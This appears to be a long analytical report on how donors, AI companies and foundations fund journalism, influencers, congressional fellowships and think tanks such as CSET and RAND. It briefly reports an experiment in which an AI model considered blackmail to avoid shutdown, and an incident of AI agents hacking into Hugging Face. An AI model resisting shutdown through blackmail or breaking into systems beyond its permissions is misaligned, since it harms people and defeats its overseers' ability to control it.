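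There is more direct evidence that the programs make journalists comfortable with AI. AJP reports that participants' confidence in using AI, teaching it and applying it responsibly rose by roughly 30 percent. It counts this as a success, which it probably is for a newsroom trying to translate emergency information. OpenAI has also trained reporters at the conferences of several journalists' associations, and Lenfest's engineers have appeared in the OpenAI Academy's training series *Building and Scaling AI in News Organizations*. A journalist who relies on ChatGPT every day may see it as ordinary office software and find warnings about AI overblown. But daily use also exposes a model's mistakes, and an editor who employs an AI engineer can ask someone other than the company how the errors happen. It is not known which effect is stronger.

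When ProPublica joined, it said it planned for an engineer to help sort readers' tips so that each reached the right reporter faster. ProPublica says it ended up hiring two engineers, with money from both Lenfest and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. Having both funders made it less dependent on the AI companies. Werdmuller recalls no pressure, but he ran the technology department, so his account is weak evidence of whether anyone on the editorial side treated OpenAI differently.

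Axios is a better test of whether a recipient will publish things its donor might dislike. Nine months after OpenAI agreed to fund four Axios newsrooms, Axios revealed in *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) that a new group, Build American AI, was planning a large advertising campaign. Axios called the group a "dark money" organization, meaning that it does not have to name its donors. It is an offshoot of Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One article can't rule out milder coverage elsewhere, but it suggests that Axios still scrutinizes groups with ties to OpenAI. Tani reported that OpenAI complained to NBC News about a reporter paid by Tarbell, so the company evidently believes that it matters who pays for journalism.

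### Paying for the message

Leading the Future is a committee that wants faster AI development and lighter regulation. The committee and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The committee itself raised $25 million in the first quarter, all from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on advertising between October 2025 and spring 2026. Its only documented funder is Leading the Future, which had given it $500,000 by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*.

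Transformer belongs to Tarbell, whose donors mostly want stronger safeguards, so it has a reason to scrutinize this group. But the same article also reported that Public First Action, which presents its campaign as a fight against "Big Tech", had named only one donor, Anthropic.

Build American AI also appears in an investigation of paid posts on the social network X. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?*, published in November 2026, identified more than 80 accounts that had probably taken money to promote articles about AI. Model Republic is linked to The Midas Project, a watchdog critical of AI companies. Model Republic's reporter, Philip Dowdell, followed the links in the posts. The links usually passed through a tracking address that contained a code for the creator and the campaign. Some led to pages whose web addresses named Urban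 Legend, an influencer marketing firm, as the source of the visit. An archived copy of the firm's software contained an agreement to pay creators for results such as clicks or sign-ups.

Dowdell found at least two dozen campaigns about AI. Most attacked AI companies as "woke", defended sales of Nvidia's chips to China or otherwise argued against regulation. Three of the promoted articles took a cautious view of the technology. Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor, but one called itself an advertisement and named Build American AI.

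The links are good evidence that Urban Legend organized the campaigns, but weaker evidence of who paid for them. Several campaigns favored Nvidia's interests, but other groups want the same policies, so this doesn't prove that Nvidia paid for them. Urban Legend declined to comment.

AI safety groups have been more open about paying creators. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns of human extinction, paid for one YouTube collaboration that drew 1.6 million views and sponsored an episode of the science show *SciShow* that drew 1.8 million. All the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026 had just over 8,000 views in total. These figures come from *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), a Washington Post report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Hiring a creator with an established audience is an obvious choice for a group that thinks the public doesn't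 know about the danger.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects through a program for online creators. The program's application form lists a budget of $100,000 a month. The institute's recorded gift to Tarbell, $150,000, equals about six weeks of that budget.

Some of these arrangements put conditions on the content. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week program in Berkeley, required creators to devote 60 percent of their output to AI's effects on society. Videos about jobs counted, and one fellow with a large following among African and diaspora women mostly met the quota that way. The rule therefore influenced creators' subjects more than their opinions. ControlAI went further in a video with the YouTube channel Rational Animations. ControlAI's chief executive, Andrea Miotti, helped write the script, and ControlAI commented on repeated drafts, according to Rational Animations'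 *What if AI just keeps getting smarter*. Tarbell's firewall would forbid such involvement by a funder in a newsroom, but Rational Animations openly presents the video as a partnership.

Hank Green, who hosts *SciShow*, defended his paid work with ControlAI by saying he wants viewers to hear a range of opinions. He pointed to unsponsored interviews on his personal channel with critics of AI hype and with an author who expects superhuman AI to kill everyone. Green said he leans toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". ControlAI evidently did not need him to agree, because it was paying mainly for his audience.

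Besides money, the prospect of a larger audience gives creators a reason to make frightening videos. Drew Spartz, who covers AI safety on YouTube, made one about an experiment in which an Anthropic model considered blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail in the research paper. The video then reached 10 million views.

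### When creators have to tell viewers

The US Federal Trade Commission requires creators to disclose payments for promoting a product but exempts political messaging, according to *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. A creator would therefore have to tell viewers about a payment from OpenAI to praise ChatGPT, but might not have to disclose one from a lobbying group to oppose state AI laws.

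The Federal Election Commission has no rule requiring influencers to disclose political payments. Four states have such rules, but only for state and local races. TikTok bans paid political content, which can discourage disclosure. One influencer hired by a candidate for governor of California said he and the campaign had agreed to mention the payment only in the comments, because TikTok removes posts it recognizes as paid political content.

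Representative Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in June 2026 that would make creators disclose payments from candidates and political committees. He concedes that campaigns could still hide payments behind several layers of contractors. As described, the bill would also not cover much of the money spent on creators' AI content, because Build American AI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute are nonprofits that can pay creators to talk about AI without mentioning a candidate.

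## Horizon fellowships: donor-paid AI advisers in Congress and federal agencies

The Horizon Institute for Public Service pays experts on AI and biotechnology to work for up to two years in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. A fellow in a Senate office may brief the senator in person, whereas a reporter or YouTube creator has to reach politicians through an audience. The fellowship began inside Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which is also Tarbell's main donor. Critics say the fellowship gave donors who fear an AI catastrophe a role in writing the law, and that the rules those donors want would protect the largest AI companies from competition.

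### From a foundation's program to a separate nonprofit

Open Philanthropy invited the first applications in July 2021 with a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Apply to the new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship!* It wanted more people to work on US policy in areas it had chosen for longtermist reasons, giving great weight to the effects on future generations. It looked for an aptitude for policy work, some knowledge of technology, and "sufficient alignment with Open Phil's longtermist interests and priorities". The application form asked candidates how their plans fitted the foundation's goals, according to the forum account of the fellowship.

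Open Philanthropy named the 15 members of the first class and their hosts. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks. Ten went to think tanks, three to federal agencies and only two to Congress. One of the two in Congress, Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked at Nvidia, joined the office of Senator Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat. The class cost Open Philanthropy $2,869,940, or about $191,000 per fellow, including the cost of running the program.

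Remco Zwetsloot, a political scientist, ran that first round. He had helped start Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that Open Philanthropy funds, and had worked for a few months as a contractor at OpenAI. While hiring for CSET, he met people who knew the technology well but were risky to employ because they had no policy experience. He said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Open Philanthropy agreed to house the project on a trial basis because he had no nonprofit. He and Joan Gass set up Horizon in 2022. Helen Toner, who was then also on OpenAI's board, was the third member of Horizon's first board.

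Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that the relationship with Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off" from the start. The foundation's spokesman, Mike Levine, likewise said it had taken no active part in screening, training or placing fellows. That may well describe the daily work, but the foundation could still influence the choice of fellows through its own criteria, which the launch post set out. Its program officer for the fellowship, Luke Muehlhauser, also answered questions about its vision in *AMA The new Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship*.

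### Who pays Horizon

Horizon started as an independent organization entirely on money from its first funder, Open Philanthropy, and that funder's affiliates. It took in $11,937,990 in 2022, according to the tax filings collected in Siviq's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. That equals the sum of $11,837,990 from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, and $100,000 from the Open Philanthropy Action Fund. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists both grants but dates the larger one to 2023, probably because donor and recipient recorded it in different years.

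The later money is harder to trace:

| Source, 2022 to 2024 | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $11.9 million | 40% |
| National Philanthropic Trust | $7.5 million | 25% |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | $6.5 million | 21% |
| Vanguard Charitable | $3.4 million | 11% |
| Six smaller funders | $0.8 million | 3% |
| **Total** | **$30.1 million** | |

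National Philanthropic Trust, Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable run donor-advised funds, accounts from which wealthy people recommend gifts. Tax filings usually name the charity that runs the account but not the person who recommended the gift. More than half of Horizon's recorded money therefore has no publicly known source, and Moskovitz and Tuna may have given more than 40 percent.

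Horizon's known donors are a mixed group. The Packard Foundation, a member of Humanity AI, gave $75,000. In 2023 the Chronicle also listed the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund, apparently the charity of Joe Lonsdale, a Palantir co-founder and Republican donor. Horizon told the Chronicle that it turns down donors who appear to want particular policy outcomes. It can afford to turn them down because it held $20 million at the end of 2024, enough to cover nearly four years of spending at that year's rate.

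### Selection, training and supervision

The Horizon Institute for Public Service doesn't ask applicants to share a donor's priorities. Its *2026 Horizon Fellowship* says it values "attitude, abilities, and knowledge more than formal credentials". In August 2022, an Open Philanthropy document said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but added that it valued "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. Horizon later dropped the passage.

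Recruitment has broadened too. University career offices advertise the fellowship, as in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). An effective altruism opportunities board still lists the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under "Global catastrophic risks".

Successful applicants take about ten weeks of part-time training, mostly online, in how Washington works and how to write for policymakers. Horizon then introduces them to potential hosts, the two sides interview each other, and a placement goes ahead only if both agree. The host and fellow decide together what the work will be. Heinrich's office said its fellow always worked under senior aides and legislative staff. Some fellows spend a year at a think tank and a second year in government.

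Fellows earn $113,000 a year and junior fellows $75,000, plus $15,000 toward health care, according to Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship*. Zwetsloot keeps salaries well below what technology companies pay because he wants people who would stay on a government salary afterward.

Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favorable assessment written for donors, found that everyone who had completed the fellowship was still in policy or public service, but said it was too early to judge the effect on their careers. Open Philanthropy had intended this, telling applicants in 2021 that much of the program's value came from moving people into careers that would include time in government. Any influence the program has should therefore last long after Horizon stops paying the fellows' salaries, when nobody has a reason to mention the donor.

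### Older fellowships in Congress

Donor-paid experts were common in Washington long before Horizon. The American Association for the Advancement of Science places scientists in Congress and federal agencies, and the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation pays for health policy fellows. TechCongress, which a former House staffer founded, has placed 140 technology experts in congressional offices over about a decade, according to *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). TechCongress's 2026 class has 16 members, who met congressional staff at a launch event alongside Horizon's fellows (TechCongress, 2026).

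Congressional offices want more fellows than the programs can supply. When Open Philanthropy designed its own fellowship, it noted that 100 offices had shown interest in 30 AAAS congressional fellows in 2019, and that each TechCongress fellow had received an average of seven offers in 2020. It expected its fellows' experience to closely resemble that of fellows in the older programs, but it selected them differently because it was "particularly excited" about fellows who shared its focus on the long-term effects of a few technologies.

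TechCongress advertises that it has no such focus. It says it holds no policy beliefs, serves both parties equally, and sets a standard of independence above the baseline in congressional ethics rules. Horizon also says it takes no policy positions, but it chose AI and biosecurity because of its founding donor's priorities. The choice of subject can serve an interest group even when a program takes no positions. For example, labor unions would readily see the value of a program that supplied only experts on AI and employment.

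### What Politico found

The program drew little attention until October 13, 2023, when Politico published Brendan Bordelon's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, had chosen Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation. Those three senators each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. So did Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for advanced AI. His fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the House Science Committee, the Senate Commerce Committee, and the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State.

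Bordelon also described the donors' ties to AI companies. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021. Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former chief executive, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Muehlhauser, the program officer who had launched the fellowship, sat on Anthropic's board. Levine replied that Muehlhauser held no financial interest in the company, and Moskovitz said any returns from his shares would go to philanthropy. Those answers address personal profit, but it is still awkward that a company director helped start a program that supplies Congress with AI advisers.

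According to Politico, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay fellows who work in Congress or federal agencies. Two ethics experts thought the law too permissive. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws that might benefit their backers. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared Horizon to a seemingly independent foundation that supplied foreign policy staff on behalf of the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC.

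Stretton's rule would be hard to apply narrowly. It would keep Horizon's fellows away from AI, the subject offices want them for, and might keep a health foundation's fellows away from health. He also overstated the case when he said the AI industry was inserting its own staffers, since a foundation was paying and most of the fellows had not come from AI companies. Skaggs asked for less and had the better argument. Horizon listed its fellows on its website, and Open Philanthropy had published the names of the first class, so Fortune (2023) went too far in calling the influence covert. But a constituent or lobbyist who met an aide with a Horizon title would have had to trace the funding from Horizon to Open Philanthropy, and from there to Moskovitz.

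The article has less evidence about what the fellows did. To show that they helped write bills, it relied on the foundation's general description of the job, which listed "drafting legislation" among a congressional fellow's possible duties, and on photographs of two fellows inside a closed Senate forum on AI. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not respond. Young's office said its fellow dealt mainly with biotechnology. The Commerce Committee's fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidizes chipmaking and research, and the committee later hired the fellow full-time. Bordelon did not identify any clause of a bill that a Horizon fellow had written, or any senator who had changed position on a fellow's advice.

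His most specific evidence about licensing concerned Jeff Alstott, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that received Open Philanthropy grants. Alstott had written a detailed licensing proposal. In an April 2023 email, he said that about 40 congressional staffers had seen it and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND said he asked this because the proposal was unfinished. Alstott was trying to influence legislation while working at an institution that the foundation supports, but he was not a Horizon fellow.

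### The charge of regulatory capture

None of the critics in the article made the whole argument alone, but their complaints fit together:

1. Donors choose fellows who share their fear of catastrophe.
2. Fellows steer lawmakers who are too busy to judge technical questions for themselves.
3. Congress spends its limited attention on future disasters and neglects bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy.
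4. It then adopts licensing, which only the largest AI companies can afford, including two with ties to the donors.

In 2021, according to the launch post, Open Philanthropy openly preferred people who shared its priorities, but the resulting class was more varied than that suggests. Three members had worked at research institutes known for studying long-term or catastrophic risks, while Krystal Jackson had been an organizer for Data for Black Lives, and Michael Yang had researched algorithmic fairness and went to work on equity in government technology. Data for Black Lives later helped hold a briefing in Congress intended to draw attention back to AI's effects on civil rights. For the classes that Horizon chose, outsiders have only Horizon's assurance that it does not screen for belief in long-term risk.

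AI expertise is scarce enough in Congress to make the second point plausible. Irwin (2026), in *Is a new job in Rep. Moran's office a sign...*, found that as late as October 2026 no member of the House appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. (Irwin writes for Transformer, whose main donor was also Horizon's main donor at first.) In most offices, an aide covers AI along with several other subjects, and technical knowledge comes from committee staff. A fellow who is the only person able to follow a dispute about testing models will have influence, whether or not anyone intended it, and a fellow on the staff of an important committee may have more.

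Offices choose their own fellows, and a senator who worries about advanced AI is more likely to want an adviser who understands it. Finding fellows in the offices that lead on AI therefore doesn't show that the fellows caused those offices to take an interest. Heinrich was already active on the subject, and Katz's duties included supporting the Senate AI Caucus. Spokespeople for Heinrich and Blumenthal said the senators made their own decisions. Spokespeople would be expected to say this, but Politico reported no evidence against it.

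Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, gave the best argument for the third point. He said there was a sense that Congress gives a technology issue one shot and then moves on, so time spent on extinction would leave less for discrimination. RAND's spokesman answered that analysts could discuss both. Analysts have years to do that, but it is less clear that a Senate committee with a few weeks for hearings can. More than half a dozen skeptical researchers told Politico for a later article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, that the network of funded staffers was skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety. They are informed witnesses, but they also had a stake in the debate because their own issues were losing attention.

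Some fellows worked on issues other than catastrophe. Zwetsloot mentioned projects on auditing AI tools for equity and on technology infrastructure in Africa, and one fellow helped run the health department's free COVID test program. Some of the alarm in Congress also faded. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said he was "freaked out" by advanced AI and called for regulation, but a year later he was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on it. If Horizon's fellows had focused Congress on catastrophe, a corporate campaign to reassure lawmakers weakened that focus fairly quickly. *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* describes the campaign, which IBM and Meta led with support from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch.

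Concern has since returned, for reasons that don't depend on the fellowships. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that AI agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September a bipartisan group of House members urged their leaders to respond to such "warning shots before true catastrophes occur", according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). These events make it harder to defend Venkatasubramanian's 2023 description of such fears as "speculative science fiction", or the assumption that lawmakers who share them must have been influenced by donors.

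### Would licensing help the largest companies?

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Politico that a licensing system would entrench the few companies able to cope with it. Levine argued instead that rules for the most advanced models would burden companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic but would not affect start-ups, because start-ups build less dangerous systems.

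Levine and Raji can both be right, depending on where legislators set the threshold. Suppose a license costs $20 million a year in safety tests and legal work. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend 0.1% of its revenue on the license, while a rival with revenue of $100 million would spend 20%. If the law covers every developer, the rival is in serious trouble. If it covers only models that cost a billion dollars to train, Levine's answer holds for small companies that are content to stay small, since they pay nothing, but Raji's objection still applies to those that try to catch up with the leaders.

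The companies' conduct only partly fits the charge. OpenAI's Sam Altman urged Congress to license advanced AI in 2023. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed the idea that June because it "looks like picking winners", although Anthropic had the closest ties to the donors of any company. By early 2026 OpenAI was trying to avoid broad regulation, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. A company that expected licensing to protect it from competitors would normally have kept asking for it, but it could also have decided that no regulation at all would serve it better.

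The later steps of the charge have less support than the earlier ones. The donors looked for like-minded people at first, and a technical adviser in an ill-informed office probably has influence. The evidence that fellows turned Congress's attention toward catastrophic risks is mostly their opponents' opinion. The last step requires a licensing law, but three years after the investigation, House members were still asking their leaders to bring forward basic safeguards.

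### Horizon's reply, and critics inside effective altruism

Zwetsloot's main defense is that Horizon fills a gap left by Congress. He told Politico that government offices should have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists don't overpower them, and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. He also said that Horizon does not direct fellows to particular offices, that fellows hold varied views about existential danger, and that the program is "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals".

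The gap is real, but pointing to it doesn't answer Skaggs, who wanted disclosure and had not asked for the fellows to leave. A program can also change policy without pursuing a policy goal, by increasing the supply of one kind of expert. Open Philanthropy acknowledged this in 2021, when it said it expected government policy to shape the effects of AI and wanted people interested in its priority areas to gain experience in government.

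People within effective altruism disagreed about the Politico article. Some thought it careless, because the movement had written at length about how likely an AI catastrophe is, a question Venkatasubramanian spoke of as if nobody had asked it. Others thought the complaint about investments, board seats and a marriage was reasonable, though one suspected that many foundations' dealings with Congress would look no better under the same scrutiny. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has in effect made the opposite complaint, that well-connected donors are too timid. She argues that many of the movement's institutions avoid funding public campaigns for a pause because they might lose influence with AI companies.

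### Companies that pay for advisers, trips and training

Seven weeks after publishing the Horizon investigation, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* that AAAS had created a "rapid response" group of AI fellows for Congress with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. AAAS said the five companies supplied about 35 percent of the program's money and that foundations, nonprofits and individuals supplied the rest, according to Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*.

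Stretton's objection applies more directly to the AAAS program than to Horizon, because the companies sell products that Congress might regulate, while Open Philanthropy was connected to the industry through its funders' investments and its staff's personal ties. But five competing donors who provide about a third of a program's budget have less power over it than a single donor who provides all of it, as Horizon's did in 2022. Horizon's defenders had cited AAAS as proof that its model was ordinary. They were right, but the comparison also shows that interested parties now commonly pay the people who advise Congress on AI.

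Companies have cheaper ways to reach the same staff. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a nonprofit linked to the technology industry flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and others. The companies were lobbying Congress to override state AI laws, and the guests included aides to co-chairs of the House Democrats' AI task force. Google's charitable arm and Microsoft also pay for a center that trained more than 300 state and local officials to use AI in 2025, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *2025 in review*. A trip lasts only days, compared with a year or more for a fellowship, but aides on a trip hear only from their hosts, while fellows answer to the office where they work.

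### Horizon in 2026

The program has grown steadily and continued after the change of administration in January 2025. By July 2026 it had more than 100 fellows and alumni and was advertising for a 2027 class to go to the same three destinations, including federal agencies. The advertisement is weak evidence of how many agencies still take fellows under President Trump. Longterm Wiki's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* reports Horizon's claim that it has helped more than 150 people move into technology policy, counting its other programs.

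Horizon's other programs may come to matter more than the fellowship. Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Program Director, Career Accelerator* describes a part-time remote course that offers career grants of up to $100,000 per person. The course began in April 2025 and had 45 people in its second group. It aims to take 100 to 150 people and give out more than $1 million each year. A fellow's biography carries Horizon's name, but someone who used a career grant to study and then got an ordinary government job would be on a public salary, with no sponsor for Skaggs to ask about.

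Irwin writes that most Republicans are reluctant to discuss the dangers of an industry so close to the president. One Republican, Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas, has nonetheless introduced a bill that would make AI companies report dangerous capabilities and security breaches. He is recruiting an AI fellow directly into his staff for the Congress that begins in January 2027, and Irwin expects other members to do the same. Moran told her that every other office has someone who handles AI along with several other duties, while his will have "an additional person" who works only on AI.

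## Think tanks funded by foundations and by technology companies

Most congressional offices have no full-time AI adviser, so their aides get much of their technical analysis from think tanks, as do reporters. Foundations worried about AI fund some of these think tanks, technology companies fund others, and several take money from both. Open Philanthropy has given tens of millions of dollars each to Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and the RAND Corporation, which have also hosted Horizon fellows. CSET could hardly have started without the money, while RAND was already a large institution funded mainly by government contracts.

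### CSET, a think tank that one donor launched

Open Philanthropy gave Georgetown University $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in 2019. It wrote on its grant page that it expected more calls for government action as AI advanced, and thought the results would depend on how well informed officials were. It believed that national security officials cared too much about technological superiority and too little about accidents and arms races. It also worried that CSET might attract "premature regulatory attention" to AI. Four years later, critics accused Open Philanthropy of steering Congress toward AI licensing.

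The choice of director mattered a great deal to Open Philanthropy. Jason Matheny had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and the foundation considered him unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. It also believed he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money, and warned that it would have to reconsider its support if he left. Matheny moved to the White House in March 2021, but Open Philanthropy added $42 million that year, when Dewey Murdick was director.

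Open Philanthropy's two grants came to $97 million. CSET announced that the second brought its total funding for 2019 to 2025 to more than $100 million, so nearly all its early money came from one donor. CSET has since found other donors. Its *Funding Policy* lists six that gave between $1 million and $10 million each, including Google's charitable arm, the Musk Foundation and the Hewlett Foundation. Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Scale AI have given less. The list gives only a range for each donor's giving. If it covers CSET's whole history, and Open Philanthropy gave only the $97 million, the foundation provided roughly 60 to 92 percent of CSET's funding.

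CSET told Politico in 2023 that it had complete discretion over its research and recommendations, and that some of its researchers emphasized AI's present harms. Its output is better evidence of its independence than these statements. Open Philanthropy had complained about officials' preoccupation with technological superiority, yet CSET called its spring 2025 symposium "How the U.S. Wins the Global Tech Competition". Much of CSET's best-known work concerns Chinese military technology and computer chips, and the risk of AI escaping human control has not been its main subject.

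CSET staff have also moved into government. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that after Matheny joined the White House, he brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET under the same law that Horizon's fellowships use. Buchanan helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China. Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested, later urged the Trump administration to keep the export controls.

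The Examiner's documents weaken the suggestion that a donor was paying for a White House adviser. Georgetown kept Buchanan on its payroll, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. Anthropic's letter shows that the company liked the policy, but so did many people who simply feared China's military. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them.

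### RAND and its president's discretionary fund

Open Philanthropy gave RAND $26 million between April and October 2023, the year after Matheny became RAND's president. It gave $5.5 million in April for training in technology policy and a research fund, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research*. Politico reported that it gave another $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. The remaining $10.5 million came in October, according to Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*.

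RAND received two more gifts in 2024. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation Technology and Security Policy Center* records $6 million for that center, and Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records $2.5 million for purposes that included a center for research on China. These gifts bring the recorded total to $42 million.

These sums are a small part of RAND's budget. The $26 million from 2023 equals about 5 percent of RAND's revenue for the fiscal year ending in September 2024, which its *Consolidated Financial Statements* put at $510.7 million. It equals about 7 percent of revenue for fiscal 2022, which InfluenceWatch's *RAND Corporation* puts at $356.2 million. Federal agencies provide most of the rest.

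The money could do more than the percentage suggests, because Matheny could spend it at his own discretion. RAND acknowledges that requests from clients and grantmakers largely determine its research topics. Money for a Pentagon study of aircraft maintenance has to be spent on that study, but a president with a discretionary fund can hire AI researchers before any agency asks for them. Open Philanthropy's October gift alone equaled almost a third of the $32.7 million in contributions that RAND received in fiscal 2024.

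Other donors have since become more important. Contributions to RAND rose to $96.7 million in fiscal 2025, and Open Philanthropy's recorded gifts can account for less than a tenth of that. The Audacious Project, through which several philanthropists give together, raised about $38 million for Canary, a project in which RAND and the nonprofit METR test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17 million of that was for METR, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), which leaves roughly $21 million for RAND.

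RAND's *Philanthropically Supported Research* states that its findings rest on evidence and don't necessarily reflect donors' preferences. RAND spokesman Jeffrey Hiday went further, telling Politico that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing RAND's analysis. Such guidelines can protect a study once it has begun, but they have much less effect on which studies RAND's president decides to fund.

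### What RAND did for Biden's executive order

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. In mid-December, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting it. He relied partly on a recording of an internal RAND meeting, held days before the signing, at which Matheny discussed the work. According to Politico, Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts, particularly for section 4. RAND replied that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

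Both accounts may be accurate, since a long written draft can also be an initial recommendation. They differ over how important RAND's work was. To settle this, a researcher would need to compare RAND's drafts with the final order and then ask White House officials which passages they would have written anyway.

Section 4 required companies to tell the government about the most powerful models they were training and to report the results of safety tests. Until officials set a different threshold, the main rule applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, more than any known model had used at the time. A start-up with a modest model had nothing to report, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could expect to reach the threshold first, which counts against the charge that the order protected large companies from small ones. Reporting is also far cheaper than obtaining a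 license, and licensing was the policy Alstott had promoted to congressional staff that spring.

The Biden administration's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) covered much more than catastrophe. Its opening paragraph lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, displaced workers and weaker competition alongside threats to national security. Critics had feared that Open Philanthropy's grantees would crowd out those subjects, but this order, the one RAND worked on most directly, included them all.

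Nearly a year later Ted Cruz (2024), then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, sent Matheny a hostile letter demanding details of RAND's role. Cruz pointed out that the order reflected all six recommendations Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. This fits Politico's report, but Alstott testified only six weeks before the order. He may have persuaded the White House, or recommended ideas he already knew officials there supported.

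Some of Cruz's other claims were wrong or out of date. He called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies, although its money comes mainly from a Facebook fortune. He described Matheny as a member of the trust that oversees some of Anthropic's board seats, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023. Cruz also presented the order as a continuation of government censorship of social media, which has little to do with the reporting rules in section 4.

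Matheny and Alstott had recently worked in the Biden White House, which is a stronger reason to doubt that Open Philanthropy's money was responsible for the order. They knew the subject and the officials, who would probably have listened to them without a grant. The money may have given them more time and staff to prepare the drafts, which is real influence but less than critics alleged. That influence was also short-lived, because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

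### Google's critics leave New America

In 2017, New America, a center-left think tank in Washington, was accused of expelling critics to please a donor. Google, its executive chairman Eric Schmidt and the Schmidt family's foundation had together given New America more than $21 million since 1999, and Schmidt had chaired New America's board until 2016. The critics worked in Open Markets, a New America team led by Barry Lynn that argued for breaking up or restraining dominant companies, including Google.

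On June 27, 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favoring its own shopping service in search results. Barry Lynn, who ran the Open Markets program at the think tank New America, posted a statement on its website that praised the fine and urged American authorities to act against dominant technology platforms. The statement disappeared and came back a few hours later. Within days, New America's president, Anne-Marie Slaughter, told Lynn that Open Markets would have to leave. Kenneth Vogel of The New York Times reported the split on August 30 in *Google Critic Ousted From Think Tank Funded by the Tech Giant*.

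Vogel had seen two emails from Slaughter to Lynn. In one, written in 2016 before an Open Markets conference on monopoly, she said New America was trying to expand its relationship with Google and asked him to "just THINK about how you are imperiling funding for others". In the other, about the separation in 2017, she accused him of endangering the whole institution but said the decision was "in no way based on the content of your work".

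Lynn blamed Google, saying that Schmidt had complained to Slaughter about the statement on the fine and that Open Markets had to leave New America because it had criticized a donor. Slaughter denied that Google had asked for Lynn's removal. She said he was being removed because he had repeatedly refused to meet New America's standards of "openness and institutional collegiality". She first called the Times story false, then conceded that its facts were largely right but argued that it had taken quotations out of context. Google said that it respected the independence of the groups it funded and had played no part in the decision.

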